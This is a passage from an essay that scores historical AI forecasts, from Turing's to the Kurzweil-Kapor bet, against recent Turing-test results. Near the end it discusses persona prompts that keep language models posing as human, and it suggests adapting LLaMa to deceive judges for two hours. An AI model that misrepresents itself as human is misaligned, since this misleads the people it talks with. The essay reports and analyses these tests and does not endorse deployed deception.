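Turing was less sure of the storage figure than the paper suggests. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951, he said that imitating the brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times the size of the Manchester computer. By the 1950 figure for that computer, the minimum is about 1.7 × 10⁷ bits, a sixtieth of his earlier number. But he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley around June 1951, in a letter Gonçalves quotes, that imitating the brain might need more storage "than we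 shall ever have". He added that people might get the storage and still fail to find the right program.

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that about sixty people working at that rate could finish the job in fifty years if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Working 300 days a year, they would write 9 × 10⁸ digits in that time, close to the machine's full storage.

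Turing's calculation doesn't support the date. He started from fifty years and worked out that he would need sixty people. By the same arithmetic, 600 people would finish in five years. The calculation also works only if programmers know what to write. In the 1951 talk, he compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to say.

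Turing wanted a faster method than programming the machine by hand. He proposed building a simple machine that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educating it, which he expected to take about as much work as bringing up a human child. He also expected that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the machine. Large language models, which learn from text, are much closer to this proposal than the Loebner programs, whose replies were written by hand, though the models' training does not resemble a childhood. Turing identified the main obstacle and the general kind of solution, but he gave no argument in his paper that fifty years would be long enough.

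### What had arrived by 2000

*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) reports that personal computers with a billion bits of main memory became common at almost exactly the predicted time. Gray called the hardware forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic". This accuracy was partly luck, because Turing never said he meant cheap desktop machines, and the largest computers had passed a billion bits years before. His engineering forecast was too cautious. Gray found that computing performance for a given price had doubled every year since 1985, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges notes in *The Turing Test, 1950* (The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook) that miniaturisation went far beyond anything Turing imagined.

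Turing also predicted that a billion bits of storage would be enough. The language models that have passed since do not support this. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Even if each needed only one bit, the model would take up about 400 times the storage Turing allowed. A scripted program like Goostman may well have fitted within that limit, but it only just reached 30%.

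The program Turing predicted did not exist by 2000. At that year's Loebner Prize, judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes, compared with the 70% Turing expected. People in the field did not think success was close either. Gray wrote in 1999 that chatbots were "still a long way from passing". In a 2000 review of the test's first fifty years, Robert French wrote that researchers had gone from unbridled optimism in the 1960s to recognising immense difficulties ahead.

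### Talk of thinking machines

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A poll would be the right way to test this prediction because it concerns what people say, even though Turing opened the paper by calling it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

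Without a poll of educated adults from around 2000, Turing's prediction can be judged only from impressions. In 1999, Gray's impression was that few people described computers as intelligent and that people were generally pessimistic about AI. Hodges, on a page he updated in 2008 or later, doubted that there had been any real progress toward artificial intelligence and pointed to philosophers who rejected the whole programme. Anyone who seriously claimed in 2000 that machines think could expect those philosophers to disagree. People did say that a slow computer was "thinking", and nobody objected, but they were using a figure of speech, which hardly amounts to a change in educated opinion.

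So the second prediction was probably also too early. But it should not count as a separate failure, because Turing expected opinion to change as the machines improved, and they had not improved enough.

### A hundred years, with no questions barred

Turing made two more forecasts on the radio. In the May 1951 talk, he called it "probable" that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or the machine. This is a harder milestone than the one in the 1950 paper, because a judge who is right 70% of the time does not find it extremely difficult to guess. The word "probable" is the closest he came to stating a probability.

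The last forecast comes from a BBC discussion recorded on 10 January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In the discussion, which Copeland's collection prints as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), Turing describes the two-party version of the test and says the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. According to IEEE Spectrum, he said it would be "at least 100 years", so 2052 or later, before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred".

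In the IEEE Spectrum article, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this remark to argue that Turing's prediction of a pass around 2000 is a myth. She is right about the 1950 paper, which predicted only a 30% pass rate. But the 1951 forecast, which Turing made only eight months before the discussion, is hard to read as predicting anything less than a pass. HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend* merges the two forecasts and describes him as confident of success within 50 to 100 years, a range that appears in neither the 1950 paper nor the 1951 talk.

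The 1950 and 1952 forecasts are compatible if in 1950 Turing meant a modest success against ordinary people and in 1952 a full pass under expert questioning. That doesn't explain the change from 1951. He may have become more pessimistic, as the letter to Worsley suggests, or he may have taken Newman's condition to mean much more searching questioning. The change is unlikely to have been a slip of the tongue, because the speakers read from prepared scripts and Turing had revised his part more than anyone else.

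### The size of the error

The table compares each forecast with the dates on which machines met the criteria. Errors are negative when the forecast was too early and positive when it was too late.

| Forecast | Criterion | Date met | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950: about 2000 | Three-party, five minutes, above 30%, accepting Goostman | June 2014 | −14 |
| 1950: about 2000 | The same, but in an experiment with hundreds of games | March 2025 | −25 |
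| 1951: end of the century | Three-party, five minutes, 50% | March 2025 | −25 |
| 1951: end of the century | Three-party, fifteen minutes, 50% | May 2026 | −26 |
| 1951: end of the century | No time limit, fooling judges as often as a man posing as a woman does | Not yet | −26 or worse |
| 1952: 2052 or later | Two-party, five minutes, 50% | May 2024 | +28 or more |
| 1952: 2052 or later | Three-party, fifteen minutes, 50% | May 2026 | +26 or more |
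| 1952: 2052 or later | No time limit, expert questioning | Not yet | Open |

The better error figure for Turing's 1950 forecast is −25 years, meaning that progress he expected to take fifty years took about seventy-five. This figure is better because Goostman's result does not establish that it met Turing's condition. It fooled 10 of 30 judges, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

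Whether the 1952 forecast was right depends on what "no questions barred" means. Judges in the recent experiments could ask whatever they liked, so if the phrase is read literally, Turing's predicted date was at least 25 years too late. If it implies skilled interrogators with all the time they want, he may still be right.

Together, the 1950 and 1952 forecasts also imply that at least fifty years would pass between a 30% pass rate and a full pass. In timed tests, the gap was eleven years if Goostman counts and close to zero if it doesn't. Turing expected the first success too early and underestimated how quickly a full pass would follow.

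None of this shows that Turing was overconfident. If "probable" in 1951 meant 70%, his Brier score for the failed prediction is 0.49, but even a well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong on about 30% of predictions made at 70%.

### Were the judges weaker than Turing expected?

Turing may have come as close as he did because he made two mistakes that partly cancelled out. He may have overestimated how fast programs would improve, but also how skilled the average interrogator would be. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in a line of Shakespeare and whether Mr Pickwick reminds the witness of Christmas. In the 2025 three-party experiments, judges mostly made small talk.

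The sample dialogue is weak evidence of what Turing expected from ordinary judges, though. It is part of his reply to Jefferson, who had said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing presents the dialogue as an oral examination to find out whether a candidate really understands. His forecast was about average interrogators with only five minutes, and he expected them to be wrong 30% of the time. He seems to have known that they would be easier to fool than an examiner.

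Ordinary judges did not make the forecast come true in 2000 either, since they correctly identified the programs nine times in ten. The argument that easy questioning helped is stronger for 2014, when Goostman's persona discouraged hard questions and the program passed by a single judge. Without that result, the earliest date in the table for the 1950 forecast would be 2025, so easy questioning may have reduced Turing's apparent error by as much as eleven years.

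### What a 30% pass rate is worth

In the five-minute, three-party experiments, judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. If 23% is the floor for a crude program and 50% is parity with people, Turing's 30% is only about a quarter of the way from the floor to parity. Among the paid online judges, who took ELIZA for the human 27% of the time, it is about an eighth of the way.

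A difference this small is hard to detect in a contest. A program no better than ELIZA would fool at least ten of 30 judges about one time in eight by luck. With several programs competing year after year, one would probably pass 30% even if the field made no progress. Reliably distinguishing a true pass rate of 30% from one of 23% takes about 300 games, ten times as many as Goostman played.

ELIZA's score does not make Turing's forecast trivial, because a crude program's pass rate depends on the judges and the format. ELIZA passed only 17% of the time when the games lasted fifteen minutes. The programs of 2000, with thirty more years of work behind them, passed no more than about 15% of the time after five minutes, so Turing's figure was at least double theirs. ELIZA may also have done better in 2025 than it would have in 2000, because judges used to fluent, helpful chatbots might not expect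 a machine to be terse and evasive.

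## How far out were the forecasts of the 1950s to the 1990s?

Few forecasters between 1955 and 1995 gave a date for conversational AI. Most predicted human-level general intelligence, which would include the ability to converse. One can score their forecasts against March 2025, when Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed most of its five-minute, three-party tests. Human-level intelligence is a harder milestone than a five-minute chat, so this comparison gives the smallest error consistent with each forecast. Even so, nearly all the forecasts were too early, most by more than Turing's 25 years.

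### The founders' dates

In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". That gives a date of 1980 and an error of −45 years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in a few kinds of work, including face-to-face services. This doesn't contradict his claim about what machines would be able to do, because employers may give people work that machines can also do if the machines are more useful elsewhere. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

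The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made at least four forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, and argued that it would need some physical representation of meaning. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years. His expected date had moved back fifteen years since 1959, and the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

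Marvin Minsky of MIT was vaguer. In 1967 he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was about 30 years too early.

A much more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not genuine. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, Brad Darrach quoted him as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, tell jokes and play office politics. Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, complained that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. The article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record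 of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981.

McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that it would take five to 500 years. That range includes 2025, but it is too wide to be a useful test of his accuracy. He was more informative about what was missing, which he put at 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins needed first.

### The RAND panels of 1964

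Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, gathered forecasts more systematically for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, in which experts separately answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, divided into six panels. Respondents spread probabilities over periods of years. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each person thought an event had an even chance of happening, then reported the median.

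The automation panel expected a machine that could "comprehend" standard IQ tests and score above 150, with a median date between 1984 and 2000. Comprehending meant responding to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, so only behaviour counted, as in Turing's game. Probably no machine could have met this description before large language models. If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the earliest plausible date, the panel was at least 22 years too early.

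Translation is harder to score because the result depends on how good the translation had to be. Gordon and Helmer listed events in order of median date, which puts the science panel's forecast for "automated language translators" between 1971 and 1975. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that computers could already translate "rather poorly and with frequent errors", perhaps well enough to give the general idea. By that standard, computers could translate before the panel finished its work. But in 1966 an official committee found that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

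The automation panel expected automated translation with correct grammar between 1974 and 1979. Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 is a reasonable date for its arrival, which makes the panel about 40 years too early. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) counts automated translators among the study's successes, which is fair only if the date doesn't matter. The study also forecast that a universal language would grow out of automated communication by 2000. No such language emerged, and good translation software has made one less necessary.

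The experts' answers converged over successive rounds of questionnaires, but did not necessarily become more accurate. The science panel's median date for the wide use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank from 66 years to 20. Someone who saw only the final round would think the experts had a fairly good idea of the date. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed, so feedback from earlier rounds may not account for the whole shift. They did not claim that the predictions were reliable, and they warned that their method could not anticipate unexpected breakthroughs.

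### A more cautious poll

In 1973, the British researcher Donald Michie reported the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, gives the number of respondents who chose each answer for when AI would reach the level of an adult human.

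| Time from the poll | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer was fifty years, which counted from 1972 gives 2022, only three years before GPT-4.5's success. Some of this accuracy comes from the coarse scale, which offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Muehlhauser reads the fifty-year answers as covering anything from 20 to 50 years. If so, the median forecast may have been well before 2022. The respondents were also forecasting adult intelligence as a whole, and a five-minute chat tests only part of that.

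Even so, the poll doesn't fit the usual picture of a field that expected success at any moment. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that nearly three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. That is now true only of the 26 people (41%) who said more than fifty years.

Forecasts that experts publish unprompted may differ from those a poll collects, because a researcher who expects slow progress has little reason to write an article about it. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no indication of how soon human-level machines might arrive. He concludes that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought such machines might arrive within a couple of decades. Some cautious researchers did publish forecasts, including the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1960 he looked forward to a period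 in which people and computers would think in partnership before machines could do much alone. He suggested it might last 15 years, but added that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

### Why experts stopped giving dates

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a prospect for the next few decades. According to Muehlhauser, this was because many had learned from the failure of the early forecasts. Programs that had looked impressive in the 1960s worked only on carefully simplified problems. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively when he visited in 1974, but that the problems looked harder by the time he joined it a few years later. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, already described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable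 to human thought. Their Delphi study asked experts when particular products would appear.

Forecasts of human-level AI remained rare even after funding recovered. The first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding that some histories date to about 1973, could also have made researchers cautious. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and one large collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

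The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Older researchers worried that the excitement would end badly again. Patrick Winston of MIT remembered being "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. If he remembered correctly, some of the early forecasts may have given dates sooner than the forecasters believed, to help win funding.

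Japan's Fifth Generation project was more ambitious about language. This ten-year plan, announced in 1981, aimed to build intelligent computers, including machines that could translate and hold conversations. It ended without a machine that could converse as a person does. Measured to 2025, the error is about −34 years, although a government programme's target may not have been anyone's best guess.

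### What the sceptics said about language

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had urged caution when optimism was at its height. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), another RAND report, he observed that people use context to understand an ambiguous sentence without first listing its possible meanings and eliminating them by rule. He thought digital computers could not do this.

Taken literally, this claim is false, because large language models run on digital computers and cope well with ambiguous sentences. But Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often used the term carelessly. Elsewhere in the report, Dreyfus made clear that he meant computers programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on explicit symbols and rules. That narrower claim has held up well. ELIZA and Eugene Goostman, whose rules and replies people wrote by hand, passed far fewer than half their games, and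 every program that has passed half its games in a three-party test learned from large amounts of text.

Histories of the field differ on Dreyfus, and some describe him as badly misinformed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with those until he read Dreyfus's report, which he found largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He admits he can't know whether it would have persuaded him in 1965. Dreyfus gave no date, so a reader could have learned that the founders' forecasts were too early, but not by how much.

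Shannon came closer to describing what eventually worked. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, one whose components work in groups and have no easily described function individually. Neural networks, including large language models, fit this description, although they run as software on conventional chips. He was also right not to expect quick results. In 1963 he thought simulated nerve nets had a long-range future but were unlikely to produce anything spectacular in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in brain research.

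The librarian Mortimer Taube predicted less accurately. He argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, because words in different languages don't correspond one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. Machines now translate, so either translation doesn't require the kind of intuition he had in mind or machines have acquired it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, raised a different objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted that a program might represent the literal meaning of an invitation to dinner, but found it hard to see how it could understand the same words as a shy young man's longing for love. He added that this did not prove it was impossible. Current language models can readily explain that an invitation may have that meaning. A pass rate does not measure whether they understand longing as a person does, so that part of his objection is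 still open. Weizenbaum's main concern was that computers should not do some kinds of work, such as psychotherapy, even if they could, which is a moral claim that cannot be scored as a forecast.

### The errors side by side

The two RAND forecasts in the table use the dates given above for translation and IQ tests. The others use March 2025.

| Forecast | Date given | Error in years |
|---|---|---|
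| Good, 1959 | About 1979 | −46 |
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | −45 |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | −47 |
| RAND panel, 1964: translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | −42 to −37 |
| RAND panel, 1964: IQ test score above 150 | 1984–2000 | −22 or worse |
| Good, 1965 | By 2000 | −25 |
| Minsky, 1967 | 1992–1997 | −33 to −28 |
| *Life*, 1970 (Minsky denied it) | 1973–1978 | −52 to −47 |
| Good, 1970 | About 1994 | −31 |
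| Michie's poll, 1972 (median) | 2022 at the latest | −3 or worse |
| Fifth Generation project, 1981 | About 1991 | −34 |

Turing's forecast from 1950, before AI was a field, was closer than most of these. The field's founders had seen real programs, which seems to have made their forecasts worse. Simon's forecast was for 20 years ahead, and three of Good's were for 16 to 24 years ahead. Two researchers set out to check the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

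### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey. A poll of dozens of people therefore counts as one prediction, as does Darrach's magazine article.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) had placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as had 13 of 33 non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They had reasons to expect this, since forecasters of AI get almost no feedback, and people are much better at predicting how long a known kind of work will take than when somebody will have a new idea, which is the kind of advance McCarthy thought would need Einsteins.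 The data did not support a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", a label for how the forecaster reached the date. That label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who offered an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about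 what the data meant. He noted that Grace could find the mistake only because they had made the data public.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by type of forecaster. The first group below consists of researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| General-intelligence researchers | 54% | 8% |
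| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers working on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the 10-to-25-year range, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference may exist only because people who expect general intelligence soon are more likely to work on it. The recount did not measure which group was more accurate.

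"Twenty years" was a common forecast, though most forecasters gave a different one. If everyone always said "twenty years", the answer would carry no information about the date, but it would eventually be right. For a five-minute conversation, that forecast was 45 years too early if made in 1960 and exactly right if made in 2005.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. In an edited version with 65 predictions, Muehlhauser traced 23 to a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012, and another 18 to a close group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s. The people who assembled the data had links to both. Only five predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, so the collection provides little evidence about forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s.

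### What a list of dates can prove

There is strong evidence that forecasters who published in the 1950s and 1960s predicted dates that were too early. The dates alone don't show whether forecasters were overconfident, because most never said how sure they were.

The few forecasters who gave probabilities look better than their reputations. Good called his 1965 forecast only "more probable than not". If that meant 51%, its Brier score is 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If it meant 60%, the score is 0.36. His 1959 range assumed that the machine would arrive within a hundred years, which he called only "odds on". Quoting him as predicting 1979 leaves out most of his doubt.

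The RAND panel gave each development an even chance of happening by its forecast date, so a well-calibrated panel should have missed about half of the dates. It missed all three of its more specific language forecasts: grammatical translation, the IQ test and the universal language. If the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated panel would miss all three one time in eight. The first two probably depended on the same advances in machine learning, so the misses are even weaker evidence of overconfidence.

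About 27% of the 63 respondents to Michie's poll expected human-level AI within twenty years. It would be a mistake to read this share as a probability, because Michie did not ask respondents how certain they were.

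## Who is winning the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor?

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. As of late 2026, there is no sign that anyone has run the test their rules require. Kapor is ahead because he wins unless a machine passes in time. But machines have already done well in shorter tests, which Kapor's argument gave little reason to expect.

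The wager was the first on Long Bets, a project of the non-profit Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

### Why each man expected to win

Kapor thought the test was too hard for a machine with no life experience. The judge can ask about anything in human experience, including the bodies, surroundings and feelings that people know at first hand. He argued that most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but never write it down, so a computer could not learn it by scanning books. He accepted that a machine might one day get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both rely on recalling facts.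 He also pointed to AI's history of failed promises, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, and doubted that the brain works like a computer.

Kurzweil split the problem into hardware and software. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations a second per connection), and he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scientists had already worked out about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the connections. Engineers would then build a machine on the same principles and educate it. Once it had mastered basic language, it could read everything people had written. He agreed with Kapor that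 emotion was the hardest part of the test, but saw responding to emotion as one more thing brains do.

The short tests count against Kapor's argument about books. GPT-4.5 has no body and learned to converse mainly from text, yet judges making small talk usually took it for the human. People evidently write enough about their lives for a machine to discuss human life convincingly for a few minutes. But Kapor's claim was about "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and few of the judges in these tests fit that description.

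Kurzweil's forecast has held up better than his reasons for it. Nobody has built the tiny scanners he expected, and the programs that pass short tests are not copies of the brain. He also thought a brain-like machine would learn to talk before it learned to read, but large language models are trained on text from the start and get their ability to converse from it.

Kurzweil has also changed his account of where the date came from. In 2002 he expected the hardware to be ready about ten years before 2029 and called the software the harder part. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said he had worked out that people's abilities required about a trillion calculations a second and that computers would reach this in 2029. That is one 20,000th of his 2002 figure. He suggested in 2002 that a program might need only a thousandth of the computing done by the neurons it imitates, but that still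 leaves a 20-fold difference. The date stayed the same despite this change, so it can't depend much on the estimate.

### The rules

Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), which he prepared in consultation with Kapor, sets up a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, take two seats and choose a third member who holds a middle-ground position. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. The committee picks three judges and three human participants, who must be strangers to the judges. It also writes the detailed procedures, including the instructions to the computer, mainly to prevent cheating.

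Kurzweil, any other committee member or the foundation can call a session and supply the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 has to raise the money for it, and the foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions.

Each session has at least three trials. In a trial, every judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours. That makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and at least 72 per session. The candidates may all invent their life stories. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

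- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

A computer can meet the first condition but fail the second. In this invented trial, the first two judges label the computer human and the third labels it a machine.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
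| Ann | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Bob | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The computer wins the vote but fails the trial, because its median rank matches only Carla's.

The rules leave open how to combine the results of the three trials. Suppose a machine is so convincing that the judges rank the four candidates at random, and each judge labels only the lowest-ranked one a machine. To pass a trial, it must finish in the top two. Its chance of doing so would be 50% without ties, but ties count in its favour and raise the chance to 9 in 16, or 56%. Its overall chance of success is then 18% if it must pass all three trials, 59% if it must pass at least two, and 92% if it must pass only one. The committee's decision could therefore matter more than a year or two of progress in AI.

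The committee would also have to interpret the definition of a human. Judges, participants and committee members must not have had their intelligence enhanced by machines, for example by using an external computer. Read literally, this rule excludes anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot, and perhaps anyone who uses a spreadsheet. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to amend a rule only if it is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

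### Two hours against five minutes

The 2025 experiments by Jones and Bergen, in which GPT-4.5 passed, differ from the bet on nearly every point.

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen's five-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's time with each partner | Two hours | About two and a half minutes |
| Hidden partners | One computer and three people | One machine and one person |
| Judges | Three people, selected by the committee | Undergraduates and paid online participants |
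| Verdict | A label for each candidate and a ranking of all four | A choice of which partner is human |
| Standard | Two judges out of three, plus the median ranks | Pass rate of 50% |
| Number of verdicts on machines | Three per trial, at least nine per session | 1,023 |
| Instructions to the machine | The committee decides | The researchers' best prompt of five |

The bet gives a judge two hours with each partner, 48 times as long as in a five-minute game split between two partners. Even in the 15-minute games that GPT-5 passed, judges had only about a sixteenth of that time for each conversation. A machine that invents a childhood, a job and a family has to keep them consistent for the full two hours, while a person can answer from memory. Kurzweil acknowledged this difficulty in 2002, writing that most people could not invent a completely convincing life story either.

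Some of the differences help the machine. An unsure judge can label all four candidates human, which a three-party test does not allow. With only three verdicts per trial, a mediocre machine is also more likely to pass by luck than it would be over a thousand games.

The instructions given to the machine could decide the result. GPT-4.5 passed about twice as often with a persona prompt as without one. The bet allows fictional histories, which suggests a persona is acceptable, but a committee whose main job is to stop cheating might object to a prompt that tells the machine how to seem human.

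### Where the bet stands in late 2026

Neither man appears to have conceded, and there is no public sign that anyone has scheduled a test session. Kapor does not seem to have commented publicly on the bet since large language models arrived, so it is unclear whether they have changed his mind. Kurzweil has discussed the bet often and has kept to his prediction of 2029.

Kurzweil did not claim victory when the University of Reading announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Response by Ray Kurzweil to the announcement* (2014), he pointed out that his book *The Singularity Is Near* had predicted such premature announcements. He had also written an imaginary news story about a disputed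 pass, which appears on a page headed Kurzweil Technologies. In the story, Marvin Minsky complains that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time, and Hubert Dreyfus demands to be the judge.

Critics have since made both complaints about real tests, so this forecast was right. It was also fairly safe, because a famous test without fixed rules is bound to attract early claims of success.

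On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Kurzweil said he expected a large language model to pass the Turing test by 2029, but only after further advances. He said a model at the time could work out how many legs ten elephants have and then fail to understand the same question about eleven. He wanted a test that lasted hours, with a judge who knew what computers can and can't do, and thought even an average engineer might not be a good enough judge. This is stricter than the rules he wrote for the bet, which let the committee choose the judges and don't require them to have any expertise.

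By 2025 Kurzweil thought the period of disputed claims had begun. In an interview that year, repeated in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said he had expected about five years in which some people would announce that a machine had passed and others would not believe them, with everyone convinced by 2029. He still saw weaknesses, including difficulty keeping up a consistent personality, which a two-hour interview would test. In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him as saying that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done", but he was talking about merging people with AI and did not mention the bet.

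Kurzweil wins the bet only if a machine passes the Turing test under the bet's rules or Kapor concedes. General agreement that a machine has passed is not enough. Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. In October 2025, users of the platform Metaculus gave him an 85% chance on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

### Could Kurzweil be right and still lose?

A commenter on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil loses under the bet's exact terms. AI companies want their models to be honest, and a model fails the test as soon as it reveals that it is a machine. A machine could therefore have every ability Kurzweil predicted and still never pass.

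The objection is weaker than it looks, because nobody had to train GPT-4.5 or LLaMa-3.1-405B specifically to pass as human. A persona prompt was enough to keep both models posing as human for five minutes, and LLaMa for fifteen. The bet's rules also let whoever calls a session supply any computer. Meta has published LLaMa's parameters, so Kurzweil could hire a small team to adapt it for two-hour conversations without relying on a company to build a deceptive product.

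The main obstacle may be that few people have a reason to organize the test. The stake is only $20,000 and goes to charity, while preparing a machine and holding at least 72 hours of interviews would take a lot of work. The strongest models might also be unavailable, since a company can refuse to let its model take part or train it to say it is an AI. If the final session has to use a weaker model, Kapor could win even though a better one would have passed.

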